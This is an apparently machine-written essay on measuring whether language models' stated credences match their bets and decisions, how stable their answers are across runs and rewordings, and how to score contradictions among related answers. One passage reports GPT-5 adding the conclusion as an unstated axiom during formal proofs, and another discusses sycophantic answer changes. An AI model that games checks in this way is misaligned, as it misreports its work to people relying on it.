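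Pal and colleagues had to use token probabilities here, because the models often refused to state a number. That may have inflated the gaps. Suppose a model's credence moves from 0.4 to 0.6, as it should, but its token probabilities exaggerate these to 0.05 and 0.95. By Bayes' rule, evidence that justifies moving from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 2.25, which would raise 0.05 only to 0.11. The examiner would then record a gap of 0.84 between 0.11 and 0.95, even though the model had updated perfectly. The method is a less plausible explanation for the worse predictions, since it produced both probabilities.

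The second experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues elicited each model's credence in two ways, as a token probability and as a stated number. They then offered it bets at the site's own probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. In one version the model was to maximise its expected money, and in the other the expected logarithm of its money, which calls for smaller bets. If its credence $c$ is above the market price $m$, the first aim requires it to stake everything on Yes, and the second requires it to stake

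$$\frac{c-m}{1-m}$$

of its money. With a credence of 0.554, a price of 0.454 and $100 to spend, that comes to about $18.30.

Under the logarithmic aim, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting would have been. The side a model chose is more informative than the size of its bet, because the model might be bad at working out how much to stake. It should bet on Yes if its credence is above the price and on No if it is below. No model chose the correct side more than 79 percent of the time in any condition, and some, including the GPT models, bet against their own credence more often than not.

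Although the models' bets didn't fit their credences, the models mostly understood the task. When Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at a price of 0.25 or 0.75, all except Gemma always chose the right side. The bets were also stable, with a correlation of about 85 to 90 percent between the sides a model chose under the two aims.

Moderate deference to the crowd doesn't explain the mismatches between credences and bets. The models saw the market price only when they bet, and a crowd's forecast is evidence, so someone with a credence of 0.6 who learns that the crowd's forecast is 0.45 might sensibly move to 0.5. They should still bet on Yes, because 0.5 is above the market price. Noise could explain some of the mismatches, when the credence and the price are close together. A fixed habit would also produce stable bets unrelated to belief. The sample prompt in the paper illustrates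 the rule with a bet on Yes, and a model that copied it would choose Yes under both aims. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from poor methods of extracting confidence.

### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 compare newer models' credences with their decisions, though neither repeats the Metaculus bets. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 on four medical tasks. A model stated the probability that a patient had a condition in one session, and in another it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

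The test requires no assumption about the model's preferences. If the stated probability sums up all the model's information about the patient's condition, then adding the model's decision shouldn't improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the decisions drew on information that the stated probabilities left out. The effect was fairly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama but only about 5 percent for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

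Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent. An agent's credence that a patient has a condition should equal the average of its credences given each possible result of a further test, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the coherence check, which suggests that an agent's credences can guide its actions without being coherent.

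In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models, including two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked the model 16 questions, three about probability and 13 that required a decision. They tried to explain all the answers with a single hidden number per case, the model's supposed credence. To test this, they inferred the number from the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the best models, one stated probability alone achieved more than 90 percent of the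 predictive performance above chance.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. For example, they could offer the model a bet that wins 4 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, which is worth taking when the credence in the event is above 1/(4+1), or 0.2. Or they could tell the model to act if the probability was above 0.2. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to take the bet than to act when given the threshold. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in this way, the difference had mostly disappeared.

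This suggests that the mismatch Pal and colleagues found was partly a weakness of older models. But most of Smolin and Wilder's measures are more lenient because they allow each model its own threshold for each question, so a model could consistently bet at the wrong odds and still be easy to predict. Their comparison of different wordings is closer to Pal and colleagues' test, but it involved no market price.

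### Whether a language model has beliefs at all

*Interpretationists* hold that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that beliefs explain. Smolin and Wilder quote a version from Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. By this standard, the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study have beliefs about the cases, and the weakest have them at best to a small degree. If no set of beliefs predicts an agent's answers, an interpretationist will conclude that it has no beliefs on the subject rather than contradictory ones.

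Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone is enough to identify a model's beliefs, and look for a representation of truth in its activations. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement.
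- *Uniformity*: it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the answers get worse.

The second criterion, coherence, affects what a consistency test can show. If researchers choose a representation because it is coherent, its coherence isn't independent evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent, since a very incoherent representation wouldn't have counted as belief. An examiner could avoid this problem by using the other three criteria to find the representation and then testing it for coherence.

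Another view is that a model plays characters, and that any beliefs belong to the character. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and further training then selects one, the "Assistant", with its own goals, beliefs and values. On this view, a model that answers one way as the Assistant and another way as a medieval astronomer isn't contradicting itself, because the answers belong to different characters.

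In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested whether playing a character changes what the model itself represents as true. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to score false statements that people of the period believed, such as that light travels through an ether. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to play a character changed its answers but had little effect on the scores. Training it on 300 in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended the false statements 14 percent of the time when someone challenged them. A more thorough method of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the statements 62 percent of the time.

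A role can be superficial or become something closer to belief, depending on the training. The probe results call for some caution because, as Sturgeon and colleagues note, the probes may track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. The model defended higher-scoring statements more often, but the correlation was only 0.21.

A related question is whether the beliefs belong to the model or to the individual session. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to an entity that exists only within a conversation. On that view, two sessions with the shuffler are two agents who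 disagree, and neither contradicts itself. Comparing sessions can then show that the model is unreliable, but not that any agent holds inconsistent beliefs.

Sceptics deny that models have beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words like "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts the next words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, but humans track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text.

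Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that a model is a cultural technology like a printing press, which passes on what people have written. They argue that even new text from a model could inherit its meaning from human text, but that the idea is harder to defend when a model appears to refer to something new. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk about what chatbots mean as a kind of make-believe.

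In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein fall between these camps. They argue that models meet the main philosophical conditions for having internal representations, but leave open whether models' behaviour is stable enough for them to have genuine beliefs and desires.

An examiner doesn't have to settle this dispute. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a state that explains behaviour as a belief would, whether or not it is a real belief. Quasi-beliefs can conflict too, so a doctor who gets incompatible probabilities from a model has a problem whichever side is right. But calling the conflict irrational, or saying that the model lied about what it believed, is justified only if the model has more than quasi-beliefs.

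### Separate beliefs for separate contexts

Even one person may have more than one set of beliefs. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he had used different ones on different occasions and never put all three together. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been divided into *fragments*, each consistent by itself. Robert Stalnaker used the same idea in 1984 to help explain why people don't see everything that follows from what they believe.

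In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) turn this into a theory of decision. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. As the agent's attention shifts, further obvious logical facts become available, and in each situation the agent chooses the best option according to its credences in that situation. *Fragmentation and Information Access* describes a mind with a table of which information is available for which purpose. Someone who easily uses the word "dreamt" may fail to think of it when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", because the information is available to them for speaking but not for solving the puzzle.

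Such failures have a competing explanation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes divided beliefs from limits on how an agent processes its representations. For an examiner, the difference would be whether the agent holds conflicting information or hasn't worked through the information it has.

Fragmentation would excuse an agent that never had occasion to bring its conflicting beliefs together. It wouldn't excuse the yes-sayer, which contradicts itself within one short conversation, or an agent that keeps both beliefs after someone has pointed out the conflict. If an examiner could invent a new fragment for every conflicting answer, even for each wording of a question, no agent could fail a test of rewordings. The examiner should therefore decide in advance which contexts might have separate beliefs, and check that the agent is stable and coherent within each.

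Even a well-organised fragmented agent can lose money. If its credence in Yes is 0.7 when it makes forecasts and 0.3 when it trades, someone who deals with it in both contexts could sell it a bet on Yes for 0.70 when it is forecasting and a bet on No for 0.70 when it is trading. The agent would pay 1.40 for two bets that together return 1.

The models that Pal and colleagues tested might have been fragmented in this way, with one credence for forecasting and another for betting. That would explain why their bets were stable but didn't match their stated credences. An examiner could test this by offering bets on the same question at many prices, each in a fresh session. If a model has a betting credence of 0.3, it should choose Yes when the price is below 0.3 and No when it is above. A model that chooses Yes at every price is probably following a habit, and its bets reveal no credence.

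## Measuring whether answers stay the same

A single answer doesn't show whether a model would answer the same way again. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 translate logic problems into formal axioms and then, in a separate step, prove conclusions from them. During the proofs, GPT-5 sometimes added axioms that weren't in the problem, most often the conclusion itself. With three runs per problem, this happened on 88 problems, but on 73 of those it happened in only some of the runs. There were 105 cases in all, an average of 35 per run, so running each problem only once would have missed more than half of the 88.

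### Repeat, reword, distract, challenge

Besides repeating the question, rewording it and adding irrelevant context to distract the model, an examiner can challenge the answer by saying "I don't think that's right" in the same session and asking again. The examiner needs to run each rewording and each distraction several times, or they may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the change.

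The examiner should report the four results separately, because pooling them can make very different models look alike. Suppose two models each answer five wordings of the question ten times, and both answer yes in 30 of the 50 runs. The first model wavers, answering yes in six runs out of ten whatever the wording. The second is sensitive to wording, always answering yes to three of the wordings and no to the other two. Two answers from the first model agree about half the time, whether or not the wording was the same. Two answers from the second always agree if the wording was the same, but only 40 percent of the time if it was different.

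Challenges also need a baseline, since a model that answers yes in 70 percent of runs may change its answer simply because someone asked again. The examiner can follow some answers with a neutral "Please answer again" and others with the challenge, then compare how often the answer changes. It also helps to count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, because a model that corrects a mistake isn't being sycophantic.

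### Scoring ten runs

Suppose the examiner asks a model in ten fresh sessions whether Ann is taller than Bob, and gets seven yeses and three noes. The simplest measure is the *share of the most common answer*, which is 0.70.

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all pairs of runs that match. Ten runs make 45 pairs. The seven yeses form 21 matching pairs and the three noes form 3, so the agreement is

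$$\frac{21 + 3}{45} \approx 0.53.$$

This is slightly lower than the 58 percent you get by adding the squared shares (0.7² + 0.3²), because that calculation also compares each run with itself.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the answers are, in bits. If $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave answer $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which comes to 0.88 bits here. It is 0 when every run gives the same answer, and for a yes-or-no question it can't exceed 1.

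| Yes–no split | Share of commonest answer | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

With only two possible answers, the three measures always rank splits in the same order. With more, their rankings can differ. If seven runs name Paris and the other three each name a different city, the share of the most common answer is still 0.70, but pairwise agreement falls to 0.47 and entropy rises to 1.36 bits.

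Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If a model answers yes in seven of ten runs, the 95 percent interval for its true rate of yes answers is about 0.4 to 0.9. With 70 yeses in 100 runs, the interval is about 0.60 to 0.78. Even ten identical answers are weak evidence that a model never answers differently, because a model that answers no in a tenth of its runs will give ten yeses in a row 35 percent of the time.

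On rating scales, measured stability depends on how close two ratings must be to count as a match. In *Can Cities Have Personalities?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 rated the personality of Tokyo in 18 runs. Among pairs of ratings of the same item from different runs, 85.4 percent matched exactly and 98.7 percent were within one point. All 18 runs gave Tokyo the same overall personality type. For New York, in three runs with different amounts of reasoning, one variant of the test produced only 48.6 percent exact matches, but 98.6 percent of the ratings were within one point. These answers would be stable enough for a user who needs only the personality type, but not for one who needs exact scores.

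Researchers also use entropy to measure how far a group of people agree, which is different from whether each person's answers stay the same. If seven people always say yes and three always say no, the entropy is 0.88 bits although nobody changes their answer. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) measured agreement among participants who chose between two made-up words. Across 50 pairs in one experiment, the entropy ranged from 0.29 bits, when about 95 percent of people chose the same word, to 1 bit, when they split evenly. To check that their figures weren't just noise, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared the halves' answers. An examiner can do the same with a model's runs.

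### Kappa and semantic entropy

A model that says no to almost everything will agree with itself almost all the time, even if it hardly reads the questions. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this. Joseph Fleiss devised it in 1971 for panels of raters, such as psychiatrists who diagnose the same patients, and an examiner can treat each run as a rater. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

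where $\bar{P}$ is the average pairwise agreement over all the questions, and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. To find $P_e$, the examiner takes each answer's share of all the runs on all the questions, squares the shares and adds them up. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gives the same answer every time on 98 of them and splits five to five on the other two, so its average pairwise agreement is 0.99. If half of the 98 settled answers are yes and half are no, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.98. If all 98 are no, chance agreement is 0.98 and kappa is only 0.44. The model is equally stable in both cases, but in the second, all its yes answers came from the two questions on which it split evenly.

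An examiner should therefore report kappa alongside plain agreement. But kappa is useless for a single question. With ten runs, it is −0.11 for every split of the answers except 10–0, where it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is also undefined for the yes-sayer, however many questions it answers.

Free-text answers are harder to compare because two runs can give the same answer in different words. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy* in 2023 to deal with this. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The examiner then calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten runs give ten different sentences, seven of which mean that Ann is taller ("Ann is the taller one", "Bob is shorter than Ann") and three that Bob is. The entropy would be 3.32 bits if every sentence counted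 as a separate answer, but after grouping it is 0.88 bits, the same as for seven yeses and three noes.

The quality of the result depends on how well the second model groups the answers. If it treats "Ann is taller" and "Ann is slightly taller" as different answers, the result will include instability that most users wouldn't care about.

### What happens at temperature 0

The tiny numerical differences that can change a model's output even at temperature 0 come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101, so the total depends on the order of the additions. A language model adds up a huge number of products to calculate the probability of each token, rounding in the same way but with more digits.

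The order can change because of *batching*. Companies that run models process many users' requests together to use the hardware more efficiently, and the number of requests in a batch can affect how the software divides up the sums. A prompt may therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the service is. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). When they changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were the same.

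If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two one-word answers, rounding will hardly ever change which one it gives at temperature 0. The measures above will therefore show perfect stability, although users who run the model at a higher temperature will often get the less likely answer.

Temperature 0 also distorts comparisons between wordings. Rewording a question can lower the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the answer, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it. Faghih and colleagues always used the most probable token, so some of the conflicts they found between equivalent questions may have come from near-ties.

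When a model reasons before it answers, its answer at temperature 0 can differ from the one it gives in most runs at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts with method A in 40 percent of runs, method B in 30 percent and method C in 30 percent. If A always leads to no, and B and C always lead to yes, the model says yes in 60 percent of runs. At temperature 0 it always starts with A, the most likely method, so it always says no.

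For a similar reason, Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, ran most of their experiments at a temperature of 0.8, to see the range of a model's choices and not only its most probable one. Pairs of small models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. For each round, Lore and Heydari averaged cooperation across about 200 players, then measured how far the ten averages departed from a smooth curve. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with a neutral description of the game, the typical departure was 0.37. It fell to 0.06 when the players could send each other short messages before choosing.

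This measures whether the group is predictable, not whether its members are stable. If 200 people played the game by flipping coins, their average would stay close to one half in every round and typically depart from a smooth curve by less than 0.04. They would look more stable than the Qwen models, even though each person chose at random.

### Right on every try

Stability matters to users mostly when the answer is also right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family repeats the same underlying task with different wording, objects or layout. A model passes a family only if it gets all four questions right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers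 in total, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. Under the 16-answer rule, they passed an average of 86 percent of the families, from 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

How far the score should drop depends on how the errors are distributed. The table is for a model that is right 97 percent of the time on a single try.

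| Pattern of errors | Calculation | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors strike independently on every try | 0.97¹⁶ | 61% |
| The model always fails the same questions, scattered among the families | 0.97⁴ | 89% |
| The model always fails the same whole families | 0.97 | 97% |

The actual average of 86 percent is far above the prediction for independent errors and close to the prediction for errors that stick to particular questions. The same is true of Astra alone, which got 97.8 percent right on a single try. Independent errors would have given it about 70 percent of the families, and fixed errors scattered among the questions would have given it about 91 percent. It actually scored 92.4 percent.

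The same errors need not recur on every try, however, and the two averages don't show how often they do. Suppose one model has trouble with only 20 of the 544 questions, scattered among the families, and gets those right on one try in five. It will score about 97 percent on single tries and 86 percent on families. A second model will get the same scores if it has trouble with all the questions in 20 of the 136 families but gets those right 79 percent of the time. Majority voting would correct most of the second model's errors but make the first model's more frequent, because the wrong answer usually wins on its difficult questions (assuming that the wrong answers agree). To distinguish the two patterns, an examiner needs the number of correct tries for each question.

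The types of error suggest persistent weak spots, though the figures cover all 18 models together and don't show whether a model failed the same questions each time. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that 31 percent of the wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 percent involved miscounting objects. The top five models did score 100 percent on a more lenient measure, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once.

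The 86 percent depends on correctness as well as stability, since a model that miscounted the mugs in the same way on every try would be perfectly stable and still fail. It also doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Faisal reports that people also got some of the original questions wrong. Human raters averaged 90.8 percent, although the test kept only questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly.

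### How a belief holds up alongside others

A person or model can be equally confident in two beliefs even if one is less secure. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is as confident that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France. If the model also treats it as plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

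Their measure, *graded belief stability*, adapts Leitgeb's sense of stability, in which a belief must stay probable given anything that the agent doesn't disbelieve. Dies and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing requirement with a fraction. Let $X$ be the set of other statements that the model believes or suspends judgement about, and let $t$ be the threshold for belief. The graded stability of a belief $P$ is

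$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements in } X}.$$

If there are 200 such statements, and the model's credence in $P$ stays above the threshold given 176 of them, then $\gamma(P)$ is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used statements about where cities are, what medicines treat, and what words mean. Some statements involved invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, about which a model should suspend judgement. A probe read the models' activations and sorted the statements into true, false and neither. To estimate a model's credence in $P$ given $x$, the researchers ran the model on the sentence "Given x, P" and applied another probe to the resulting activations.

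Typical graded stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines. Credence in a belief explained only 39 to 47 percent of the variation in its graded stability across the three domains. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because different models tended to have trouble with the same statements. But the correlations between models were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31, and Dies and colleagues acknowledge that the statements or the shared method of measurement might explain them.

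The researchers then tested whether less stable beliefs changed more when challenged in conversation. They paired beliefs with similar credences but different graded stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. After each challenge, they recorded the probability the model gave to its original answer. On average, this probability changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

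But the effect was small. The median difference was 1.1 percentage points per challenge for cities, 2.6 for medicines and 2.2 for words. The 95 percent interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations and entirely below it in one. The 36 results aren't independent, since they reuse the same 12 models and three sets of statements.

More movement also doesn't mean that the model changed its answer. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7, back to 0.9 and down to 0.7 again, the average movement is 0.2 per challenge. It is also 0.2 if the probability stays at 0.9 for two challenges and then drops to 0.3, but the answer changes only in this second case. A model should sometimes change its answer. Dies and colleagues warn against maximising graded stability, because a false belief that no counterevidence changed would score very well.

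It is unclear how closely the probes track the relations between beliefs. To train the probe for "Given x, P", the researchers gave the sentence the same label as $P$ unless $x$ was false, in which case they labelled it "neither". The label didn't depend on whether $x$ was relevant to $P$. Most facts about cities are unrelated to each other, and learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change anyone's credence that Oslo is in Norway. A low score may therefore partly reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs the model's activations, which would make the measure more a test of distraction than Leitgeb's theory suggests.

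The scores also depend on the method. One alternative probe gave broadly similar results, but another gave weaker ones. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional credences differently, the beliefs ranked in a similar order but their scores clustered near 1. A score of 0.88 is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same probe and the same estimate. An examiner also needs access to a model's activations to calculate the score, so the method won't work on a model available only as a chatbot.

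## Finding contradictions among yes-or-no answers

A respondent that says yes to every question gives the same answer in every run and still contradicts itself. To detect the contradictions, an examiner has to compare its answers to different questions. The examiner chooses a set of questions with known logical relations, asks each one in a fresh session, and checks whether all the answers could be true at once.

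Checking for contradictions doesn't require knowing which answers are right. If a model answers yes to "Are whales fish?", "Do all fish have gills?" and "Do whales have gills?", its answers are consistent, although the first and third are wrong.

A model questioned in fresh sessions can't fit later answers to earlier ones. But a conflict between sessions may come from instability, as with the shuffler, so the examiner should ask each question several times and also run the whole set within one session. The examiner should keep the model's settings the same throughout. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* found that changing the configuration between related questions roughly doubled the rate of contradictions in four models.

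### Four logical relations

Most tests use one of the relations in this table. The last column gives the share of sets in which the coin-flipper contradicts itself.

| Relation | Statements | Contradictory answers | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p; not p | yes–yes, no–no | 1/2 |
| Contraposition | every A is a B; everything that isn't a B isn't an A | yes–no, no–yes | 1/2 |
| Transitivity | every A is a B; every B is a C; every A is a C | yes–yes–no | 1/8 |
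| Conjunction | p; q; p and q | yes–yes–no, yes–no–yes, no–yes–yes, no–no–yes | 1/2 |

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives an example involving negation, in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, describe a contradiction among three related answers. The question-answering model Macaw answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

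The agent that always says yes contradicts itself only on negation. Its answers to the other three sets can all be true together, and so can the answers of an agent that always says no. A test without negated statements can therefore give a perfect score to an agent that ignores the questions.

An agent that always answers "I don't know" passes even the negation test. To detect this, Mohammad and Hasan's *Coherence Under Commitment* adds the model's score for a statement to its score for the negation. A low total shows that the model avoided a contradiction by committing to neither. A simpler precaution is to report how many questions the model answered.

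A model can also pass a transitivity test by rejecting one of the premises. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) therefore counts a test of this kind only if the model accepts both A and "if A then B". If the chain in the table is likewise counted only when the premises are accepted, the coin-flipper's failure rate rises from 1/8 to 1/2. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* looks for models that accept the premises in separate queries and then deny the conclusion. Its 3,200 test suites include multi-step inferences.

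### How many answers to flip

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a single slip like complete confusion. A finer score is the smallest number of answers that the examiner would have to flip to make the set consistent. If $a_i$ is 1 when the agent answers yes to question $i$ and 0 when it answers no, and $w_i$ is the correct answer in world $w$, the score is

$$d(a) = \min_{w} \sum_i |a_i - w_i|.$$

Suppose a fourth person, Dan, joins Ann, Bob and Cat, and an agent compares all six pairs. It says that Ann is taller than Bob and Cat, that Bob is taller than Cat and Dan, that Cat is taller than Dan, and that Dan is taller than Ann. Two groups of three are circular: Ann, Bob and Dan, and Ann, Cat and Dan. Flipping the answer about Dan and Ann removes both contradictions, so the score is 1.

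The score doesn't always identify the mistake. Flipping any one of Macaw's three answers about sparrows would make them consistent, so logic alone can't determine which is wrong.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, use a version of this score that they call revision cost. The models they test read a case file, such as a schedule with capacity limits, and judge whether it entails a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("unknown"). A program called a solver then checks whether the file and all the answers can be true together. An answer of "unknown" makes no claim that could cause a contradiction, so a model could score perfectly by never answering anything else. Salla and colleagues therefore report how often models give that answer. Their definitions are more useful than their figures, because two of their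 tables give different baseline accuracies for DeepSeek-R1, 80 and 68 percent.

Larger sets of questions are harder to answer consistently because a smaller share of the possible answer patterns is consistent. If we ask who is taller in each pair of $n$ people of different heights, there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible patterns of answers, but only $n!$ are consistent, one for each ordering by height.

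| People | Questions | Consistent patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |

Dividing the number of flips by the number of questions only partly corrects for this. The examiner has to flip an average of 8 percent of the coin-flipper's answers with three people, but close to half with a very large group. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of questions with the same size and structure. A large set of uncertain claims may also be inconsistent through no fault of the agent, as in the preface paradox.

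Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare the dates of 20 works such as books and films, 20 ancient figures and 20 recent figures, and the positions of US cities and states. They asked about each pair in both directions, so 20 items made 380 questions. They then counted the answers they had to reverse to make them all consistent, and divided that number by 190. Reversing more than 190 is never necessary, because any ordering or its opposite agrees with at least half of the answers. A score of 10 percent therefore means reversing 5 percent of the answers.

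DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7 percent on the works, 9.5 percent on the ancient figures and 1.1 percent on the recent ones, which corresponds to 7, 18 and 2 reversed answers out of 380. Smaller models did much worse, with Llama 3 8B scoring between 24 and 27 percent on these three sets and DeepSeek-V2 16B between 56 and 84 percent. The coin-flipper would average at least 50 percent, because answering in both directions would alone make it contradict itself on half of the pairs.

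These scores are upper limits because Lin and colleagues used an approximation. No known method quickly finds the smallest number of reversals for every large set. For Qwen2-7B's north–south comparisons of the states, the approximation gave 20.7 percent, while a second method found an ordering that required only 15.8 percent.

Lin and colleagues also gave models ten relations among 11 members of a family and asked them to work out the rest. DeepSeek-R1's answers made one person both a great-grandfather and a grandmother. The paper reports "inconsistency" of 9.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.0 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini on this task, but its formula gives the share of wrong answers, which need not conflict with the model's other answers.

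### Separating contradictions from mistakes

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines the same problem on a larger scale. It introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of logically related questions (1,904 questions in total), and tests 18 models on it. The strongest model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0 percent of individual questions correctly, but its answers were consistent in only 46.7 percent of the sets.

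The paper's abstract doesn't define a consistent set, and the gap of 36 percentage points means different things under different definitions. Suppose a set counts as consistent only if every answer in it is right. The average set has 1,904/493, or about 3.9, questions. If GPT-4.1 made independent errors on 17 percent of questions, it would get about

$$0.83^{1904/493} \approx 0.49$$

of the sets entirely right. The actual 46.7 percent is within sampling error of this, so the gap would be no evidence of anything beyond ordinary mistakes.

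The gaps ranged from 36 to 57 points across the 18 models, and the largest is harder to explain this way. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the gap couldn't exceed about 46 points with sets of this average size, whatever the model's accuracy. A model with a gap of 57 points must spread its mistakes over more sets than chance would. This would happen if, for example, it always failed on one kind of question and most sets contained one.

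If a set counted as consistent whenever its answers could all be true together, GPT-4.1's result would be much worse, because about 263 of its sets would be contradictory. Independent errors would put at least one mistake in only about 253 sets, so practically every set with a mistake would have to contain a contradiction. But many mistakes don't cause a contradiction. For example, if an agent gets each of the three questions about Ann, Bob and Cat wrong 5 percent of the time, 14 percent of its sets will contain a mistake, but fewer than 5 percent will be contradictory. The stricter definition therefore seems more likely.

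An examiner can avoid the ambiguity by reporting how many sets are entirely right, how many are wrong but consistent, and how many are contradictory.

### Tests that need no right answers

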